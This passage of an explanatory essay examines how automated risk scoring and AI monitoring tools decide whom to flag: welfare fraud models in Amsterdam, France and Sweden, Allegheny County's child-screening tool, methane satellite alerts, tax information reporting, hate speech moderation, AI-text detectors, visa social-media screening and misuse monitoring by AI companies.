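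The city then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationality and less to people with non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for cases that had not needed investigation. The two groups' shares of wrong flags became almost equal on the test data. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

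In mid-2023 the city tested the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and both gains disappeared. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of the original bias.

The model probably flagged too many people because its cutoff was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the cutoff would have been easy. Nobody has explained the reversed bias, and chance may account for part of it. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of everyone, a 22% gap would mean 88 wrongly flagged women and 72 wrongly flagged men, a difference that could easily arise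 by chance.

The official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot in November 2023. At a city council meeting a few months later, he said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The project's staff had wanted about another year of testing. Applications went back to caseworkers, who, according to the city's analysis, also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, so the evidence doesn't show that stopping made the process fairer. Politics explains the decision better, since a scandal over wrongful fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents had brought down the Dutch government in 2021.

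### A French model trained on random checks

France now offers a test of whether replacing biased training data with random checks is enough to solve the problem. The national family benefits fund, CNAF, which pays benefits to 13.8 million households a month, introduced a new risk model in January 2026. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains that the agency built the model from random checks of 12,000 representative files. CNAF excluded gender, nationality, address and past checks from the inputs. It also keeps the model fixed for several years instead of retraining it on the cases it selects, which prevents selection feedback.

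The model still gives higher scores to many poorer households. In the version for periods before a recent reform, the score rises if a household receives minimum-income support or a top-up for low-paid workers, and rises with the amount of benefits. It falls if income exceeds one and a half times the minimum wage. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026) quotes CNAF telling France's highest administrative court that its targeting tends "by construction" to fall more on low-income households than on better-off ones, though less on households with no income at all.

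The higher risk comes largely from the benefit rules. A payment that depends on a household's changing income gives people more chances to make a mistake than a fixed payment does. Because the checks were random, the higher risk can't simply reflect whom the agency suspected in the past.

CNAF's model targets overpayments of at least €600 that last six months or more, which 18% of the randomly checked files contained. It does not target underpayments, although they make up a quarter of the money that CNAF's checks correct. CNAF defends this choice by estimating that 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. That estimate is a reasonable argument for recovering money, but the choice directs checks toward people who are likely to lose money as a result. CNAF also told the court that selecting files at random, or by the largest amounts, would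 change the pressure on some groups.

The cost of checking explains little of whom the risk score selects. CNAF ran 31.5 million checks in 2024, and 92% of them were automatic corrections based on data from other agencies. The risk score prompted 166,000 checks, less than 1% of the total, but these included almost half of the home and other on-site visits, which take the most labor.

Better third-party records are now removing some of the errors. Since March 2025, CNAF has prefilled income declarations nationwide with data from employers and social insurance bodies. It expects far fewer mistakes as a result, but plans to move the staff this frees to serious fraud and to more checks based on the risk score. Claimants may therefore make fewer errors without facing fewer investigations.

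La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, and 14 other organizations have asked the court to stop the scoring, which they say is discriminatory. They rely partly on an internal CNAF study in which recipients of several benefits were overrepresented in the top 5% of scores. CNAF disputes that the study is reliable evidence of discrimination. The case was still pending in February 2026.

A 2024 investigation by Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet led Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, to examine a fraud model at the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*. The agency used the model to choose which claims for temporary parental benefit to check. According to IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), the agency withdrew the model in the summer of 2025 and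 had no plans to bring it back, so IMY closed the case that November without ruling on whether the model was lawful.

The best explanation for whom welfare systems flag is that eligibility rules create both the agency's records and many of the possible errors, and the agency's target then determines which errors count. The French random checks support this fairly well. The Rotterdam evidence shows clearly how a model responded to people's traits, but not how far its scores departed from real differences in rule-breaking. Because all of these systems score only people who claim or receive benefits, none can show whether the state checks poor people too much compared with rich people who owe it money. The IRS's random audits allow that comparison because they cover both groups.

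### Which families have a record

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score in child protection since 2016. When someone reports possible neglect to the county's hotline, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates the chance that the child will enter foster care within two years. Staff see this estimate as a score from 1 to 20 and decide whether to investigate. The default for the highest scores is to investigate, but a supervisor can override it.

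The tool draws on the county's own records, which include data on births, Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), mental health, substance abuse, jail and probation, according to an Associated Press report that the Pulitzer Center republished. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that such records make poor families look more dangerous. She wrote that the model "confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting," a line that a critic of the tool quoted in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2018). For example, a mother's drug treatment appears in public data if Medicaid covers it but may not if she pays a private clinic, although the risk to the child could be the same.

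The same critic pointed to a possible feedback loop. If someone reports a family because it is poor, and the family is still poor a year later, someone may well report it again. Each report adds to the county's child protection records, which are among the data the county used to build the tool.

Another difficulty is that the predicted outcome, placement in foster care, is a decision by officials and not a direct measure of harm to a child. If officials have been quicker to remove children from poor homes, a model can predict those removals accurately and still repeat the mistake. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to answer Eubanks's objection.

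County officials reply that making these decisions without the score would be worse. NCJA's *Child welfare and AI debate mirrors criminal system's struggle* quotes Erin Dalton, who directs the county's human services department, as saying that workers should not have to make around 15,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information." Officials also stress that workers can disagree with the score and that it does not apply to reports of physical or sexual abuse. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) records that a second version, introduced in December 2018, changed the predicted outcome and the data sources. Eubanks's criticism of particular inputs may therefore not apply equally to every version.

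The county's defense has some merit because the tool scores only families that a teacher, neighbor or someone else has already reported. Even better software would not score a wealthy family that nobody reports.

The AI Incident Database's *Pennsylvania County's Family Screening Tool Allegedly Exhibited Discriminatory Effects* summarizes a 2023 American Civil Liberties Union analysis, which found that the tool led to higher rates of investigation for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents. These results support the worry about public records, since disabled people often depend on public services.

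But a gap in scores doesn't establish that the tool widened the gap in investigations. That depends on what staff would have decided without it, and human screening can be biased too, as Amsterdam's caseworkers show. Allegheny County has also contested earlier reporting on race. Its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page links to the county's reply disputing several points in a 2022 Associated Press article, and to a separate response from Carnegie Mellon University researchers who said the article had misrepresented their work.

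Data is the most plausible explanation for why some reported families score higher than others, but the law also contributes. The tool covers neglect reports about inadequate housing, so a family can come under suspicion for something it can't afford to fix. The tool's inputs make Eubanks's mechanism credible, but the evidence on the size of its effect is much weaker than the tax evidence because the county has no equivalent of a random research audit. It could hardly investigate families at random to measure unreported neglect.

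### Satellites that find leaks at large companies

Methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, escapes from wells, pipelines and other equipment. Companies and governments long relied on estimates of how much escaped, and a company that underestimated its leaks had little reason to fear correction. Satellites changed this because they can measure a large plume whether or not the company keeps good records. This example suggests that low-cost checks do not always favor the powerful.

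The United Nations Environment Programme's International Methane Emissions Observatory runs the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS). It combines data from 17 satellites to find very large emissions, then sends the government concerned a free alert. Down To Earth's *Plug the leaks* reports that MARS had sent more than 3,500 alerts about events in 33 countries by October 2025.

Few methane alerts received a response. The response rate rose from 1% to 12% in a year, and the International Energy Agency's 2026 guide for governments, *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, still put it at about 12%. According to New Energy World, the observatory calculates the rate over a rolling 12 months by dividing the number of emission sources for which it has received a response by the number for which it has issued an alert. A response requires the government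 and company to investigate the cause and share information about the event.

The response rate doesn't measure repairs, since an operator might answer an alert without fixing the leak, or fix a valve without telling the United Nations. The rate therefore doesn't support headlines claiming that companies ignore nearly 90% of leaks. But according to Energi Media's *Fossils' response to methane leaks improves too slowly*, the observatory had documented only 25 cases in which MARS helped bring about or verify a cut in emissions. That is one for every 140 alerts, although several alerts can concern the same source.

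Cheaper detection doesn't make the rest of enforcement cheaper. Suppose a regulator has $100,000. Finding a leak costs $1,000, and investigating it, identifying the operator and securing a repair costs another $9,000. The regulator can deal with 10 leaks, or 11 if satellites make detection free. It might also choose larger leaks from a longer list, which could matter more than the extra case, but most of the newly detected leaks would go unrepaired. The IRS is in a similar position with the EITC, where its scores flag far more returns than it can audit.

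The cost of follow-up doesn't fully explain the low response rate, because the countries that respond most are not the richest. Energi Media reports rates at or near 100% in Yemen, Argentina and Oman. Earthworks' *Big Oil's big methane is still a big problem* cites a rate of 2% for the United States, where MARS has tracked about 1,300 very large oil and gas emission events since 2022, roughly a tenth of the world total. The comparison is imperfect because a country with few alerts can answer all of them more easily, but a lack of money seems unlikely to explain the US rate.

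The more likely obstacle is that nobody has to reply to the alerts. MARS only sends notifications, and the United Nations can't fine a company that ignores one. The main industry reporting scheme, the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership, is also voluntary, and its 153 member companies cover 42% of global production. A national government could attach deadlines and penalties to the alerts, so requiring a reply is largely a political decision. The evidence that voluntary replies are the obstacle is only suggestive, because no study has compared similar countries with and without a duty to reply.

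Tax and welfare agencies control the payment, which gives them a power the methane observatory lacks. The IRS can hold a refund until a family proves its claim, and Amsterdam can delay a benefit while it investigates an application. In both cases, a person under suspicion who doesn't respond goes without the money, and the agency has less work to do. A company that ignores a methane alert can keep operating, and the observatory has to follow up.

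## How do people and firms respond when only some things are checked?

People and companies often know roughly what an agency can check, and they adjust. A plumber who learns that card companies now report card payments to the IRS might declare all those payments, ask customers for cash, or claim more expenses. Optimization pressure is how strongly repeated scoring, selection and penalties push people toward whatever the agency measures. It can lead people to follow the rules, or to break them where the agency doesn't look.

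### Two tasks and one measure

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) ask why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to bonuses. They argue that tasks compete for a worker's effort, so a bonus for a task the employer can measure also encourages the worker to neglect tasks the employer can't measure.

In a simplified version, a tax examiner puts effort $t_1$ into closing cases, which managers count, and $t_2$ into searching for hidden income, which they can't count. Each unit of effort on closing earns a reward $b_1$. Each unit of searching earns $b_2$, which might just be professional pride. Work is tiring, and more so if the examiner is already working hard on the other task. The examiner maximizes

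$$b_1t_1+b_2t_2-\tfrac12t_1^2-\tfrac12t_2^2-\tfrac12t_1t_2,$$

and as long as both efforts are positive, the best choice is

$$t_1=\tfrac43\Big(b_1-\tfrac{b_2}{2}\Big),\qquad t_2=\tfrac43\Big(b_2-\tfrac{b_1}{2}\Big).$$

A larger $b_1$ therefore lowers $t_2$. Suppose $b_2$ is 6, and the agency values a unit of searching three times as much as a unit of closing.

| Reward for closing cases | Effort on closing | Effort on searching | Value to the agency |
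|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Managers who look only at closed cases would see output triple while the value of the work fell by a quarter.

This result depends on the last term in the formula, which makes each task harder as the examiner does more of the other. Without that term, the examiner would put the same effort into searching whatever the bonus. If searching the books also made cases easier to close, a larger bonus would increase effort on both tasks. Similarly, closer checks on one line of a tax return push cheating to another only if the taxpayer can use one in place of the other, so a claim of displacement needs evidence in each case.

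### Income the agency can see

Denmark's tax agency tested how people report different kinds of income, and Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) analyzed the results in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*. The agency drew a random sample of 25,020 employees (a group that included pensioners and unemployed people) and 17,764 self-employed people. It assigned half the sample to thorough, unannounced audits of their 2006 income and did not audit the other half. These audits took 21% of its audit resources that year. The next year it sent some of the employees, chosen at random, letters warning of either a certain audit or a 50% chance of one.

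According to the 2010 draft of *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, people evaded tax on 0.3% of the income reported by third parties, such as employers and banks, and on 37% of self-reported income. Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022), citing the published version, say the rate for self-reported income may exceed 40%. Either figure is a minimum, because even thorough audits miss some evasion. But third parties reported about 95% of all income, so the audits found only 1.8% of total net income missing. Past audits and warning letters changed what people reported on their own but had no effect on the income that third parties reported.

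The draft explains this with a model of when evasion pays. Suppose an agency catches 5% of evaders and adds a penalty of half the evaded tax. Evading another krone of tax then costs 7.5 øre on average, so a purely selfish person should hide everything. But this treats the chance of detection as fixed. Let $p$ be that chance, $\theta$ the penalty as a share of the evaded tax, and $\varepsilon$ the percentage by which $p$ rises when hidden income rises by 1%. The person stops hiding income where

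$$p\,(1+\theta)(1+\varepsilon)=1.$$

Someone with wages on record can fairly safely hide a little of their self-reported income, but hiding any of the wages raises the chance of detection to nearly one, because a computer compares the declared wages with the record. At that point $\varepsilon$ is very large, so the person declares the wages in full even though audits are rare.

The same divide appears in the IRS's estimates, which put misreporting at about 1% for wages and 55% for income that third parties report little or not at all. Individuals failed to report $381 billion in income tax for 2022, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*. Of that, $179 billion was due on income with little or no third-party reporting, including $117 billion on the income of sole proprietors outside farming.

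The IRS had planned to update these estimates in fall 2025, but the 2022 figures were still the latest in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. The estimates can't prove that records make people report income honestly, because employers usually withhold tax from wages as well as reporting them, and people who want to hide income may choose work that pays cash.

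A change in what the IRS requires is better evidence of cause. When the IRS began to require a Social Security number for each dependent, the number of dependents claimed fell by 7 million, and most of the vanished claims were fraudulent, according to a 1991 study cited in *Does credit-card information reporting improve small-business tax compliance?* (Slemrod, Collins and colleagues, 2017). The requirement could expose invented children, who have no Social Security number, but it could not show where a real child lived, which is the question in many EITC audits today.

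### Ecuador's notices

Ecuador's tax agency knew more about what companies sold than about what they spent. It could add up the purchases that a company's business customers reported, and also use card, customs and bank records. In 2011 and 2012 it emailed almost 8,000 notices to companies that had declared less revenue than these records showed, asking them to correct their past returns. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) compared the companies' returns before and after the notices.

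Only 11% to 19% of the companies filed a correction, depending on the round of notices. Some never got the email. Others probably guessed that little would happen, because the agency could legally prosecute only if it had delivered a notice by hand. A company that ignored the notice kept its money, unlike an EITC claimant who did the same.

When the notice stated the agency's figure for their revenue, companies that raised their reported revenue added 93 cents per dollar of discrepancy, and 36% of the companies that filed corrections matched the figure exactly. The first round of notices gave no figure, and companies added only 36 cents per dollar. Companies seem to have declared about as much as they thought the agency already knew.

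They also raised their reported costs, by 96 cents for each dollar of added revenue. Taxable profit therefore rose by

$$(1-0.96)\times 0.93\approx 0.037,$$

or less than four cents per dollar of discrepancy.

If every company in the last two rounds had accepted the agency's figure and changed nothing else, tax collections would have risen by $193 million. The companies that filed corrections account for about $23 million of that, but the notices brought in only about $2 million. The agency lost most of the potential money because companies didn't respond. Those that did respond reported higher costs, which offset most of the extra tax they would have paid.

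Carrillo and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that honest mistakes explain much of this, although a company that had forgotten part of its business would also add both revenue and costs. Of the notified companies, 28% had originally declared no revenue, and more than half of the discrepancies were above $50,000. Companies most often added to "Other Administrative Costs," which an agency can hardly verify.

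But some of the added costs were probably real. The agency's staff said they looked at a company's profit rate when choosing whom to audit, which gives a company a reason to hide sales and costs together so that it looks small but normally profitable. Of all company returns, 26% reported lower costs than third parties had recorded. A notice about revenue would lead some companies to report real costs they had hidden. The study can't separate these from invented costs. The agency would need in-person audits to do that, and the notices were meant to avoid that expense.

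A Greek program told small firms what it would measure, exempting them from audit for a year if they reported a profit margin above a set target. *Clearing the Bar* finds that participating firms reported much higher taxable profits than ineligible firms, and that the program raised revenue. But firms could also cut their reported sales by up to 40% to help reach the margin. Suppose a firm reports €100,000 in sales and €10,000 in profit, and the target is 15%. It can declare another €5,000 of profit, or it can keep the profit at €10,000 and declare only about €67,000 in sales. Either way it avoids an audit, but it pays more tax only if it declares the extra profit.

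### Card payments in the United States

A similar offset appeared in the United States, where the IRS has much stronger powers, which suggests that weak enforcement alone does not explain the Ecuadorian result. Since 2011, card processors and services such as PayPal have reported many businesses' electronic sales to the IRS on Form 1099-K. Slemrod and colleagues studied the tax returns of sole proprietors from 2004 to 2012 and found that this reporting had a fairly small effect overall.

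Slemrod and colleagues then looked at the businesses most likely to respond, the roughly 10% that declared receipts within 5% of the amount on the form. The form prompted up to 30% of this group to file a business return for the first time, which is a gain for the IRS. Those that already filed raised their reported receipts by up to 24% and their reported expenses by up to 13%, mainly under "Other Expenses." The two percentages have different bases, so their difference isn't the change in profit. The researchers conclude that the higher expenses largely offset the higher receipts. They had no audit results for these years, so they can't say how many of the expenses were false.

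Adhikari, Alm and Harris (2020), in *Information Reporting and Tax Compliance*, find that the form had significant effects on compliance, which varied across types of business reporting. The study covers only the form's first two years.

The Danish, Ecuadorian and US results are consistent with each other if the effect of checking depends on whether the records cover everything used to calculate the tax. For most employees, the employer's report covers nearly all of it. A business pays tax on revenue minus costs, so if only its revenue is recorded, it can still change the costs it reports. Checks can reduce total violations where the records are complete, but can shift them to unrecorded items where the records are partial. Carrillo and colleagues cite a similar shift outside income tax, in a study of Philippine customs where a crackdown on one way of avoiding duties led importers to use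 another.

### Who has room to move?

The warehouse worker can change little on the tax return. The employer reports the wages, so the worker controls only the claim for the children and perhaps whether to report some cash from weekend jobs. If the IRS checks the claim more strictly, the worker can prove it or give it up. The study of EITC letters found that some people entitled to the credit probably give it up.

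The plumber can leave out cash jobs, invent expenses, or put private spending through the business. A form that reports card sales blocks only one of these methods. The owner of a large partnership has even more options and can pay an adviser to find them.

The same pressure therefore does more to correct the taxes of people with simple finances. It can also make the agency's data misleading. Once an Ecuadorian company had matched the agency's figure, the discrepancy disappeared from the records, though most of the missing tax was still unpaid. A model that looks for gaps in revenue would score the company as honest, and an agency that measured its success by the number of gaps closed would see a large improvement.

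Carrillo and colleagues suggest that governments could limit deductions to costs that are easy to verify. That would make it less useful to invent costs, but a plumber who lost the receipts for pipes couldn't deduct them. They also argue that third-party records and traditional audits may work best together, with examiners concentrating on what the records don't cover. This makes it harder to save money by replacing field audits with automatic notices, because a notice about revenue is much more effective if the company expects that an examiner may visit to check its costs.

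### The agency's own targets

Agencies also respond to what others measure. If Congress judged a tax agency by its no-change rate, the agency could lower the rate by looking for small, predictable errors, as the random forest classifier did in the simulations. It could also select the same cases but close more of them without a reply from taxpayers, since the IRS records an unanswered letter as a change. As with the Greek firms, a measure can improve even when what it is meant to track does not.

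Other performance targets favor different audits. Di Gregorio and Paradisi note that tax agencies tend to concentrate their audits on large firms, possibly because agencies expect one large audit to bring in more than several small ones. They also report that small firms account for 43% of unpaid tax in the United Kingdom. An agency judged by revenue per audit would have reason to neglect small firms, while one judged by revenue per dollar spent, or by the number of people it checks, might focus on them. An agency told to audit more rich people can respond with cheaper audits, which may help explain why the IRS audited more high earners by mail in fiscal 2025.

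The IRS may be changing how it measures its success. In April 2026 its chief executive, Frank Bisignano, told the Senate Finance Committee that the agency was reviewing the "actual addressable tax gap." Johnson, who set up the IRS's current research program on unpaid tax, considers this a valid way to guide operations but wants the agency to keep publishing the full estimates on schedule (*Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*).

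There is a good argument for an "addressable" figure, because no agency can collect every dollar owed and a target far out of reach gives managers little guidance. But if the IRS defines "addressable" as what examiners can find with their present skills and records, the target leaves out profits hidden in partnerships because the IRS is bad at finding them. Managers would then get no credit for training specialists who could find those profits.

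Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests putting less weight on any one count or measuring the neglected work. Random research audits come closest to measuring it, but the IRS now does far fewer of them.

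## Where do AI monitoring tools look, and whom do they miss?

AI lets organizations screen millions of essays, posts and conversations at almost no cost per item. People still have to spend time checking whether flags are right, hearing appeals and correcting mistakes.

Suppose an agency oversees two groups of 100,000 people each, and 1% of each group breaks a rule. The agency has digital files on only the first group. A tool that catches 90% of rule-breakers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 1,890 people in the first group, 990 of them wrongly, and no one in the second. If staff can investigate only 500 flags, the agency has to drop the other 1,390 or act on them unchecked, and more than half of those flags would be wrong.

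The tool helps the investigators. If they opened 500 of the first group's files at random, they would find about five rule-breakers, while 500 flags lead them to about 240. But both groups break the rule equally often, and all of the extra enforcement falls on the people whose files the agency already had.

### Hate speech in eight languages

Social media companies get their data free from users' posts. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) measured how much hate speech Twitter (now X) left online. They drew samples from all public tweets posted on one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries, either at random or in proportion to early engagement. Native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets according to Twitter's policy. The researchers chose tweets regardless of whether Twitter had flagged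 them, so the samples could reveal what the company missed, much as random audits do for the IRS.

Five months later, 20.4% of the hateful tweets had disappeared, some because users had deleted them. Hateful tweets disappeared 2.6 percentage points more often than others, a gap that chance could explain. The gap was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content. Twitter's policy banned hate, but its enforcement seems to have found mainly scams and adult content. German law required the company to remove illegal hate, yet hateful tweets in German were removed no more often than those elsewhere. Tonneau and colleagues suggest this may be because fines under that law were for failures of reporting and procedure, not for failures to remove content.

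Removal rates did not differ detectably by language, but a simulation in which software ranks tweets and moderators review the top of the list did show a gap. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, they prevented a meaningful share of engagement with hate in English, French and German, and almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. A lack of training data can't fully explain the simulated gap, since there is plenty of Spanish and Portuguese text to train on. The gap also depends on the number of tweets in each language and the number of moderators the company assigns to it.

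Human review accounts for most of the cost. In the simulation, three people check each English tweet, at 100 tweets an hour and $20 an hour, so reviewing each tweet costs 60 cents. About 0.29% of tweets were hateful, so moderators reading at random would spend roughly $207 for each hateful tweet they found. But half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that software scored highest, and moderators who read only those would spend about $13 per hateful tweet. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that preventing 80% of engagement with hateful English tweets would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's yearly revenue.

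Removing posts automatically would save that money, but no setting of the software caught most of the hate without also removing many harmless posts. Among tweets with the top 0.5% of scores, 38% were offensive but not hateful. The software also misjudged tweets that quoted hate without endorsing it. Narrow training data may contribute to such mistakes. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) cites a hate speech dataset in which one author wrote 90% of the racist tweets.

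The Twitter study covers only languages that already had a public hate speech dataset, so it leaves out the worst-served ones. *Think Outside the Data* (2025), which draws on interviews with 22 experts in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua, describes how companies have repeatedly failed to deal with ethnic hate speech in Swahili and have wrongly removed Tamil news articles as dangerous speech. People who mix languages in one sentence are even harder to serve. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), most safety evaluations contain no mixed-language text.

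Users can usually appeal when a platform removes their posts, but the targets of a hateful post that the software never flagged have no decision to contest until they report it. Outside researchers sampled the unflagged tweets using data access that Twitter offered in 2022. Tonneau and colleagues warn that such access keeps shrinking.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Many universities run students' essays through software that estimates whether AI wrote them. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven such detectors on 91 English-test essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1% of the Americans', as Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) recount in *Different Time, Different Language*.

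The likely reason was that some detectors looked for predictable wording. A language model can assign a probability to each word, or piece of a word, given the ones before it. For a text of $N$ pieces, let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gave to piece $k$. The text's average unpredictability, or entropy, is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{p_k}.$$

AI-written text tends to have low entropy, but so does writing by people who use a small vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT improve the word choices in the Chinese students' essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them as AI-written, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that reprints the study.

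Those figures don't describe the leading commercial detectors today. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran the detector GPTZero on the essays from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program. It flagged almost none of the essays from before ChatGPT, and they found no sign that it falsely flagged international applicants or people who had taken an English test more often than others. In 2025, it flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. Since false flags were rare, most of that gap is probably because a larger share of international applicants used AI, which the program had forbidden.

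The bias also depends on the language. Al Ali and colleagues found that essays by non-native writers of Czech have *higher* entropy than those by native schoolchildren, probably because grammatical mistakes make Czech text less predictable. They tested three kinds of detector and found no systematic bias against the non-native writers.

Free detectors are much less reliable. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote before ChatGPT. Their false-flag rates ranged from 0% to 100%. After professional editors polished the manuscripts, one detector's rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, while another's rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. The study had no native writers for comparison, so its results don't show whether the worst tools are biased or just bad at judging academic prose.

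Companies that sell AI detectors tend to set them to avoid false accusations, which makes them miss more AI-written text. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), the commercial detector Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. It missed 26.5% of AI-rewritten abstracts in the social sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences. If the false-flag rate were the same for student essays, a university that scanned 100,000 human-written ones would wrongly flag about 20, though the margin of error allows for as many as 110. Miss rates also depend on language. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram caught 71% of AI-written texts in languages other than English, and an open detector caught 36%.

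AI detectors may not catch the people a university most wants to find. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, took 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, none of which Pangram or GPTZero flagged, and had an AI model improve the prose. Pangram then flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. But when they ran AI-rewritten abstracts through a "humanizer", software built to evade detection, neither detector flagged more than 4%. A student who openly uses AI to polish a draft could therefore face more risk than one who has AI write the whole essay and disguises it.

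Karr and colleagues argue that this puts multilingual students at particular risk, since they may rely on AI for translation or clearer wording. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't test any such students, and they asked the model to make the prose sound more human, which goes beyond correcting grammar.

A scan costs little, but a fair misconduct hearing takes hours of staff time, and the student has to find drafts and notes to prove they didn't use AI. British students can complain to an outside body, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator. *Catching the wrong students* (2026), from the British higher education think tank HEPI, reports that the adjudicator published four cases about AI accusations in July 2025. Three involved international or second-language students, and the adjudicator at least partly upheld three of the four complaints. HEPI sees these cases as the predictable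 result of unreliable tools. However, four published cases can't show how common wrong accusations are, and HEPI supports its argument with the 2023 test of older detectors.

Researchers can measure well how often detectors wrongly flag human writing, because they have many essays from before ChatGPT that they know people wrote. They have no similar collection of current AI-written essays that escaped detection, so they have to estimate misses from AI text they produce themselves, which real students may disguise better.

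### Visa holders' social media

The US government reviews the online activity of most applicants for temporary visas, according to Fragomen, an immigration law firm. Public information about the role of AI comes largely from the plaintiffs' allegations in a lawsuit, and the court has not ruled on whether they are true. Three labor unions sued the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies in October 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

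UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), from the United Auto Workers and two other unions, alleges that the government uses AI to help review the accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. It cites press reports, official cables and testimony by officials. Homeland Security analysts send some of what they find to the State Department, whose officials decide whether to revoke a visa. Immigration agents can then arrest the person. The unions say the agencies are looking for views the administration dislikes, including criticism of the United States and support for Palestinians. Officials have said they are targeting antisemitism, hostility to America and support for terrorism.

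The people under review supply much of the data. The complaint says that applicants for work permits, green cards and other benefits have to disclose their social media accounts. Citizens who post the same opinions don't hand over such a list. The unions argue that automation makes it possible to process the activity of all 55 million visa holders, far more than staff could read.

We can only infer how often the tools misread posts. The software in the Twitter study misclassified posts that quoted hate as endorsing it, and performed worst in non-European languages. Similar errors here would endanger a student who quotes a slogan to criticize it or who posts in Arabic. A mistake would also do much more harm than deleting a tweet, because the person could lose the right to stay in the country.

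The screening may already be changing which posts it can find. According to the complaint, visa holders are deleting posts, closing accounts and avoiding protests and union activity. If that is right, the government is suppressing lawful speech by people who have done nothing wrong. People with something to hide can also delete posts, so the posts that remain may come more often from people who didn't expect trouble.

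Challenging the screening as a whole is hard because a plaintiff must first prove standing, meaning an injury that the court could remedy. Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers* (2025) reports that two documentary film organizations failed to prove standing when they challenged the rule that visa applicants disclose their social media history. The unions were still arguing about standing in May 2026, according to Law360's case page, *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. In July 2026, another court temporarily blocked a policy of refusing or revoking visas because of certain kinds of work, but Fragomen notes that the order left the social media reviews in place.

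Random checks, which reveal a lot about tax compliance, would be hard to defend here. Officials would have to read the posts of people nobody suspects to learn what the software misses, and that would extend the surveillance the unions object to.

### Misuse of AI models

An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor its customers, because it receives every request along with the account that sent it. Software can scan those requests for signs of fraud, hacking or weapons work. If someone downloads a model and runs it on their own machine, the developer doesn't receive their requests. The evidence doesn't include measured rates of misuse for both groups of users, so the rest of this case is inferred from that difference in records.

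Scanning one conversation takes little computing power, but an investigator may need a long time to tell a criminal from a security researcher testing a client's network, because the two can make nearly identical requests. If the AI company closes the researcher's account, the researcher can ask it to reconsider but may have no outside body to turn to.

Suppose 1,000 people misuse AI, 600 of them through a company's service and 400 with downloaded models. The company bans 300, of whom half switch to a downloaded model and the rest stop. Misuse in the company's logs falls by 50%, but total misuse falls by only 15%. As with the plumber's invented expenses, the result depends on whether one method can replace the other. If the downloaded model is much weaker, or the person can't get it to work, the ban prevents more harm than this example suggests.

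The company could also have people read a small random sample of the conversations its software did not flag. This would show what the software misses, but customers would lose some privacy. The sample would not cover downloaded models, so evidence of their misuse would have to come from victims, police or the companies that rent out computers.

### Could cheap review reach expensive targets?

There is a good case that AI will shift enforcement toward wealthy people and large firms, whose affairs are expensive to examine partly because there is so much to read. Suppose an inquiry into a company involves 50,000 documents, and an investigator who costs $60 an hour needs two minutes for each. Reading them all costs $100,000, while checking a simple benefit claim for five minutes costs $5. If software finds the 2% that matter, the reading costs $2,000. Checking the claim can't get much cheaper,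 so the company inquiry goes from costing 20,000 times as much as the claim check to 400 times as much.

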